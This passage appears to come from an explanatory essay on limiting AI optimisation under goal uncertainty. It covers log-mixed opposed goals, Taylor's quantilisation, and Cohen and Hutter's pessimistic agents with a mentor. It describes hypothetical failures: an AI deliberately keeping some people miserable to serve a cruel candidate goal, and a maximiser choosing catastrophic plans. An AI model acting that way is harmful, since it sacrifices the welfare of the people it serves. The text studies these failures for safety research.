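Armstrong's argument for committing in advance to the likelier goal also applies to such squares, but it offers little reassurance if the harm is extreme. His example has two candidate goals: creating as many flourishing lives as possible, and negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. He is especially concerned about cases where the future could be worse than extinction by the standard of one candidate goal.

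Opposition between goals also makes small errors in their probabilities more harmful. Such an error changes the outcome only slightly if some compromise is nearly as good under each goal as the best plan for that goal. But if every compromise is just an average of two extremes, the same error can switch the AI from one extreme to the other. Armstrong expects opposed goals to produce this second situation more often than goals that merely compete for resources.

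The most direct opposite of R1 is a goal of making people unhappy. A preference for simple goals does not rule it out, as *The Pointers Problem* also notes. Suppose R1 runs from 0, where everyone is miserable, to 1, where everyone is happy, and the AI gives it a probability of 90%. The remaining 10% goes to the opposite goal, 1 − R1. A weighted sum gives 0.9 × R1 + 0.1 × (1 − R1), which is highest when everyone is happy. The weighted log mix is

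0.9 × log R1 + 0.1 × log (1 − R1)

which is highest when R1 = 0.9. The log mix therefore does worse than the plain sum here, because the AI deliberately keeps some people miserable to serve the cruel goal. Designers could measure each goal's gains from what would happen if the AI did nothing. No plan would then benefit both goals, so the AI would leave people's happiness as it was. Otherwise, the designers would have to remove cruel goals from the list, which requires some knowledge of what people want.

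### Limiting how far the AI optimises

Quantilisation, which Taylor introduced in 2016, limits the search for high scores instead of trying to perfect the goal. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving. The AI ranks the actions by how well they score on its goal and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. No action is then more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution.

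Suppose one in a million ordinary plans would lead to a universe full of videos, and all such plans score extremely highly under R2. An AI that maximised R2 would certainly choose one of them. A quantiliser with q = 1% would choose one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, even if nobody had told it what is wrong with these plans. The quantiliser could also rank plans by the log mix, so designers can combine the two methods.

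The limit also applies to good plans. If one in 10,000 ordinary plans would be a breakthrough for human happiness, the quantiliser would choose such a plan at most 1% of the time. The risk of disaster also adds up over repeated choices. If each decision had a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, 10,000 independent decisions would have a 63% chance of at least one. A smaller q makes the AI more effective and more dangerous, and Demski finds it appealing that designers can use a smaller q when they are surer of the goal.

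Quantilisation also needs a safe base distribution. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* objected that, if we ranked every possible arrangement of Earth's atoms, even most of the top 1% would be worthless. Demski replied that the base distribution should cover actions or plans, such as random commands to a robot's motors, rather than states of the world. The distribution should resemble the situations the AI already knows, but he admits that it may not keep the AI in familiar situations if other powerful systems are changing the world.

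Pessimistic agents offer a stronger guarantee in theory. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many models of the world, each of which predicts both events and rewards. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. A mentor, who may be a human, acts for the agent when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when the worst-case reward of every policy is 0.

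Consider any event that has never happened, such as the agent releasing a generated video. One possible model matches the true one exactly until that event and then predicts a reward of 0 for ever. Nothing the agent has observed can count against this model, because the event has not happened yet. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model on its list and avoids causing the event, even if nobody has described the event or recognised it as dangerous. The probability that the agent never causes the event before the mentor does is at least

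1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the altered copy's prior probability divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, the agent needs a β of 0.9999999 for a 99% guarantee. With a β of 0.999, the formula gives no guarantee.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor and asks for help less and less. It can earn more than a mentor who tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, because it learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But it treats unprecedented good events like unprecedented bad ones, so it would probably not be the first to find a cure for a disease. And the guarantee protects people only from events that the mentor never causes.

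The results on reward describe what happens in the long run, without specifying how long the agent needs. Cohen and Hutter also assume realisability, meaning that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers. Including every model that a computer could in principle run would make this assumption almost harmless, but it would make the agent's calculations intractable.
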